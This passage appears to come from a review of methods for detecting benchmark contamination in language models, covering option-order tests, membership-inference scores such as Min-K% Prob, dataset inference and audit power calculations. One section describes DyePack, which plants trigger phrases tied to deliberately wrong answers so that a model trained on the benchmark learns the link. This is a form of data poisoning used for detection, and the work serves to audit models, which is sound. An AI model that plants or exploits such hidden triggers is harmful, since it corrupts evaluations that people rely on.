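Ni and colleagues' precision and recall figures imply that after one pass the method flagged about 20% of the MMLU questions it should have cleared, far above the 4.2% expected by chance. LLaMA2 may have seen some of these questions in its original training, or the options may not be in random order, since question writers tend to list numbers from smallest to largest and put "all of the above" last. On CMMLU, the implied rate was about 5%, close to chance.

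This matters for their audit of 35 open models on four benchmarks. They describe leakage of MMLU as a serious concern, but they also found little difference between models, as one would expect if the order of the options caused the result. But on CMB, a Chinese medical benchmark, the method flagged 42% of the questions for Qwen2-72B. CMB questions have five options and so 120 possible orders, which puts the chance rate below 1%. The method flagged roughly a tenth as many questions in the same file for models outside the Qwen family, so a natural-looking order can't account for most of the 42%.

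Ni and colleagues also have a second rule for cases where a developer may have reordered the options before training. It flags a question if any order scores highest by an unusually wide margin. This rule worked much less well. With their best threshold, it was 51% accurate on MMLU after one training pass, no better than guessing, and 80% accurate after ten. Even after ten passes, it flagged about a quarter of the questions the model had not trained on. Ni and colleagues rank models by this rule, so their ranking is less reliable than the CMB result.

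### Planting marked examples before release

Benchmark authors can also plan for detection in advance. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, add marked examples to a benchmark, named after the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes. The method only needs the model's text answers:

1. Choose several trigger phrases, such as "Go with your gut feeling."
2. For each trigger, draw one answer option at random as its target.
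3. Add questions that contain the triggers, and label the target as the correct answer whether or not it is.
4. After release, ask a model the marked questions. A trigger counts as a match if the option that the model picks most often with it is the target.

A model trained on the file tends to learn to link the trigger to the target. In a first trial with a single trigger, Llama-2-7B-Chat picked the target for 9.2% of the marked questions before training on them and 97.5% after one pass.

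One trigger isn't enough to accuse a model of contamination. With ten answer options, a clean model that always picks the same option when unsure has a 10% chance of matching the trigger's assigned answer. In Cheng and colleagues' one-trigger test on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, two of the five clean models matched.

With several triggers, each has a chance of 1/K of matching for a clean model, where K is the number of options. The draws are independent, so the number of matches follows a binomial distribution. For eight triggers and ten options, the probability of seven or more matches is

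8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 7.3 × 10⁻⁷

or less than one in a million. This false positive rate is exact, and unlike in the order test it needs no assumption about how the benchmark came about, because the randomness comes from the authors' own draw of the targets.

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned five models for one pass on benchmarks in which a tenth of the examples were marked. On MMLU-Pro with eight triggers, every contaminated model had at least seven matches and no clean model had more than one. They also tested Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, using opening phrases such as "Thank you for your question!" as targets. The weakest result with six triggers was four matches, which gives a false positive rate of 0.127%.

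These experiments provide little evidence about pretraining, where a benchmark would be a tiny part of the data. Cheng and colleagues did mix 1,500 MMLU-Pro examples with 5,200 from another benchmark. With eight triggers, the contaminated models then had five to eight matches, so even modest dilution weakened the signal for some of them. The researchers lacked the computing power to test the method on billions of tokens.

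The method can't help with benchmarks that are already public, and a developer could try to filter out the marked questions or train the association away. The list of questions with deliberately wrong answers may also be hard to keep secret, because anyone who scores a model on the benchmark needs it. A developer could use the list to delete those questions.

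## Scoring token probabilities and auditing whole benchmarks

The order test works only if the training data kept a benchmark's examples in sequence. A tester can avoid this requirement by scoring each question separately and treating a high probability as a sign that the model trained on it. But some questions are easier to predict than others, so the tester has to know how an unseen question would score. This usually requires a set of questions known to be absent from the training data, which the order test doesn't need. Most of the dispute over these methods is about where that set comes from.

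### Min-K% Prob

The simplest score is the average log probability of all the tokens in a text. Perplexity, a common measure, is the same quantity on a different scale. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed averaging the log probabilities of only the least probable k% of the tokens. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probability, while a text from the training data contains fewer. They called the score Min-K% Prob and set k to 20 after trying values from 10 to 50.

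Here are two made-up texts of ten tokens each. With k = 20, the score is the average of the lowest two.

| Text | Log probabilities | Average of all ten | Min-K% Prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1, −0.4, −2.3, −0.2, −5.1, −0.9, −0.3, −3.9, −0.6, −0.2 | −1.40 | −4.50 |
| B | −1.0, −1.8, −1.2, −1.6, −1.4, −1.3, −1.5, −1.9, −0.9, −1.4 | −1.40 | −1.85 |

Perplexity doesn't distinguish the two, but Min-K% Prob scores B as more likely to be in the training data. *Gap-K%* (Kwak and Kim, 2026) explains that a later version, Min-K%++, first subtracts from each token's log probability the mean over all the tokens the model could have produced at that point, then divides by the standard deviation.

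Shi and colleagues tested their score on WikiMIA, a dataset they built from Wikipedia articles about events. Its 394 members are articles created before 2017, and its 394 non-members are articles about events from 2023 onwards. Across five models, Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for perplexity.

They also trained LLaMA-7B further on 27 million tokens of mostly web text, in which they planted 200 examples from each of four benchmarks, and held out another 200 from each as non-members. The average AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.84 for perplexity. This is better evidence than the WikiMIA result because the members and non-members come from the same benchmarks. The small gap also suggests that averaging over all tokens, as perplexity does, already captures most of the signal.

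The planted examples were probably easier to detect than real contamination. They made up about 0.1% of the text, a far larger share than a benchmark would have in a corpus of trillions of tokens. Detection also depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each training step. When Shi and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth, the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.64 for BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and from 0.74 to 0.56 for TruthfulQA.

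The effect of corpus size is less clear. As Shi and colleagues added more web text, the planted benchmark examples became easier to detect, perhaps because they stood out more. But when they mixed news articles with other news articles, adding more text made detection harder. The largest corpus in these tests had only about 26 million tokens, so it's hard to say which pattern would hold in real pretraining.

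### Dates and other differences

WikiMIA's members and non-members differ in date as well as in whether a model trained on them. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed how much this matters in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* by separating the two groups without a language model, using a classifier that looked only at which words each text contained. At a false positive rate of 5%, it found 94.7% of the members, while the best published attack, Min-K%++, found 43.2%.

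The comparison is a little unfair, because the classifier learned from labelled examples and the attack did not. But even a simple rule based on the dates mentioned in each text found 52.3% of the members. Min-K%++ may detect more than dates, but a good result on WikiMIA is no evidence that it does.

Das and colleagues found similar problems in seven other datasets, including one whose members and non-members were only a month apart. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and research papers posted that month were about 25 times as likely as those posted in February to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting term from a conference with a March deadline.

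In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) instead used the Pile's own training and test portions, which cover the same period. They tried five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. No AUC reached 0.6 except on code from GitHub. On Wikipedia articles, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.517 for the largest model. When they replaced the non-members with articles from August 2023 or later, the AUC rose to 0.719. The model had not changed, so the higher figure mostly reflects the choice of non-members.

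Duan and colleagues blame both the single pass through the corpus and the heavy overlap between unseen texts and the training data. In the average unseen Wikipedia text, about a third of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the Pile's training portion.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a still cleaner comparison. Developers shuffle the training data in advance, so the texts a model has trained on by some point differ only by chance from those it will train on next. Wang and colleagues took Pythia models at step 97,000 and used earlier texts as members and texts from the next 1,500 steps as non-members. Classifiers given only the text did no better than guessing, which suggests that the two sets were alike.

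They then tried six attacks, including Min-K% Prob and Min-K%++, on models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above 0.5. With 1,000 texts in each set, each AUC is uncertain by about 0.025 either way, so the attacks could have missed a very small effect. Wang and colleagues note that attacks that pretrain many reference models can succeed, though they need far more compute.

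Newer scores show the same gap between datasets. Kwak and Kim's method measures how far each token falls short of the model's top prediction. For Pythia-12B, it had an AUC of 0.75 on WikiMIA's 128-token texts but only 0.52 on general web text from the Pile.

Detection can work much better on fine-tuning data. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers, identified eight assumptions behind the detection methods, and tested three:

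- Models give higher probability to text they have seen.
- They memorise it word for word.
- Their predictions are more certain when continuing it.

On pretraining data, the average AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53 in every domain. On fine-tuning data, the results varied widely. For one model fine-tuned on medical datasets, perplexity had an AUC of 0.99 on one dataset and about 0.59 on another. Reinforcement learning will probably weaken these scores further, since it rewards a model for good answers instead of training it to reproduce a text.

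Zhang, Das and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (2024). To prove that a model trained on particular data, the tester must know how often the test would flag a model that hadn't. Measuring this directly would require retraining the same model without the data, which an outsider can't do. Comparing the suspect data with later or similar texts is a poor substitute because those texts may differ from it in other ways. The objection doesn't apply when the benchmark's authors randomize part of the data themselves, as Cheng and colleagues did by planting randomly chosen answers.

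### Adding up weak signals

In the earlier made-up example of a single exposure, the score of one question distinguishes seen from unseen questions with an AUC of about 0.51. Averaging the scores of 1,000 independent questions raises the AUC to about 0.81 for distinguishing a fully seen set from an unseen one.

LLM Dataset Inference, a method by Maini and colleagues, combines several probability scores into one and tests whether the suspect texts score higher on average than unseen texts of the same kind.

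*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri et al., 2024) adapted the method to texts of different lengths. For Pythia-6.9B and research papers from the Pile, the AUC was 0.501 for single sentences, 0.697 for whole papers and 0.943 for collections of 500 papers. The paper found that detecting collections requires an AUC above about 0.51 for single paragraphs. Paragraph scores were too weak for web pages and GitHub code, and the AUC for 500 documents was only 0.55 for web pages and 0.50 for code.

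The best pretraining result required far more text than most benchmarks contain. The papers average about 14,000 tokens, so a collection of 500 papers has about 7 million tokens, while a benchmark of 1,000 questions with 100 tokens each has 100,000.

Detecting fine-tuning data took much less text. Puerto and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on question-answering datasets and got an AUC of 0.79 for single questions and 0.99 for sets of only 20. They present this as a reply to Zhang and colleagues. The result shows that the signal can be strong, but Puerto and colleagues already had non-members from the same source, which an outsider would still have to find.

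Two other methods try to avoid the need for known non-members:

- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a small generator on part of the suspect dataset and uses its output as the unseen text. It then checks whether the audited model's probabilities help to distinguish real text from generated text, beyond what the wording alone reveals.
- CoDeC puts another example from the same dataset before each text and reports how often this lowers the text's probability. An extra example usually helps with an unfamiliar dataset but is less useful, or even harmful, if the model has already learned the dataset.

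### Results on known training data

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, compared these three methods on 25 models. They used benchmark-sized samples and knew which splits each model had trained on. Only 201 of the 335 outcomes (60%) were correct. The table totals their results by method. CoDeC can also return "uncertain", which counts as incorrect.

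| Method | Pythia, parts of the Pile | OLMo 2, benchmarks | Medical and Polish models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28/32 | 12/18 | 65/94 | 105/144 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12/32 | 13/15 | not tested | 25/47 |
| CoDeC | 16/32 | 9/18 | 46/94 | 71/144 |

The OLMo 2 results look better than they are because the three models had trained on only one of the six splits tested, GSM8K's training split. Labeling every split clean for every model would have been correct in 15 of 18 cases.

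LLM Dataset Inference did well on Pythia, where it had unseen text from the same source. Its errors on OLMo 2 were all false positives. It flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP (reading-comprehension questions that require counting or arithmetic) for all three models, though none had trained on them. Zarzecki and colleagues used each benchmark's test split as the unseen text and suspect the two splits differ in difficulty or style.

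Post-Hoc Dataset Inference had too little text to train a convincing generator. With 2,000 texts per dataset, a classifier could distinguish real from generated text without using the audited model's probabilities, reaching AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90. Zarzecki and colleagues then used text from generators trained on nearly all of each Pile subset, which is more text than any ordinary benchmark contains. Those AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the number of correct outcomes on Pythia rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

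CoDeC couldn't distinguish between the splits of a dataset. It flagged every part of the Pile, whether or not the model had trained on it. Among the three OLMo 2 models, it flagged GSM8K's unseen test split for two but the training split for only one. Averaged over many datasets, its scores were higher for pretraining sources than for unseen benchmarks. Zarzecki and colleagues therefore recommend using it to compare many models on one dataset and look for outliers.

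They also audited three families of models whose training data is not fully public. LLM Dataset Inference flagged GSM8K's training split for Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 but not for Gemma 3, which also had lower CoDeC scores. They infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on that split. This is plausible, but the negative result alone is weak evidence, because the same method missed the training split of MedQA-USMLE, a set of medical exam questions, for all seven medical models.

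### How much contamination an audit can detect

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate in advance what an audit could find. Suppose that a model trained on a fraction α of a benchmark's questions, and that this raised the score of each exposed question by e standard deviations on average. The average over the whole benchmark then rises by αe. With m independent questions, the standard error of that average is 1/√m. To detect the rise with 80% power and a false positive rate of 5%, it must be about 2.486 standard errors, so the smallest detectable fraction is

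α ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

With e = 0.5 and m = 1,000, the smallest detectable fraction is about 16%, so the audit would usually miss a leak of 5% of the questions. Halving the smallest detectable fraction requires four times as many questions.

This assumes that the tester already knows the average score of unseen questions. If the tester has to estimate it from 250 clean examples, the effective m falls from 1,000 to 200, and the smallest detectable fraction rises to about 35%. For the single exposure in the made-up example, e is only 0.04, so the tester would need about 3,900 questions to reach 80% power, even if the model had seen every question.

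The scores also depend on the form of contamination. Shihab and colleagues trained a small Pythia model on four copies of each of 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark. Exposure raised the scores by 1.01 standard deviations for exact copies and 0.70 for paraphrases. Training on the answers alone had no measurable effect, so an audit of this kind would probably miss a leaked answer key.

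The formula proved unreliable for small samples. Shihab and colleagues used it to choose sample sizes that should have given 80% power in nine controlled tests, but the actual power ranged from 1% to 74%. When they instead chose sample sizes by simulating the planned test on known members and non-members, power was 79% to 92% in eight of the tests. In the ninth, the simulation found no adequate sample size. The formula should be more accurate with 1,000 questions, but the 16% figure is only a rough guide.

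Both the formula and the simulation require examples that the model is known to have trained on and similar examples that it has not trained on. An outsider usually has neither for a closed model, so they can't turn a negative result into an upper limit on contamination.
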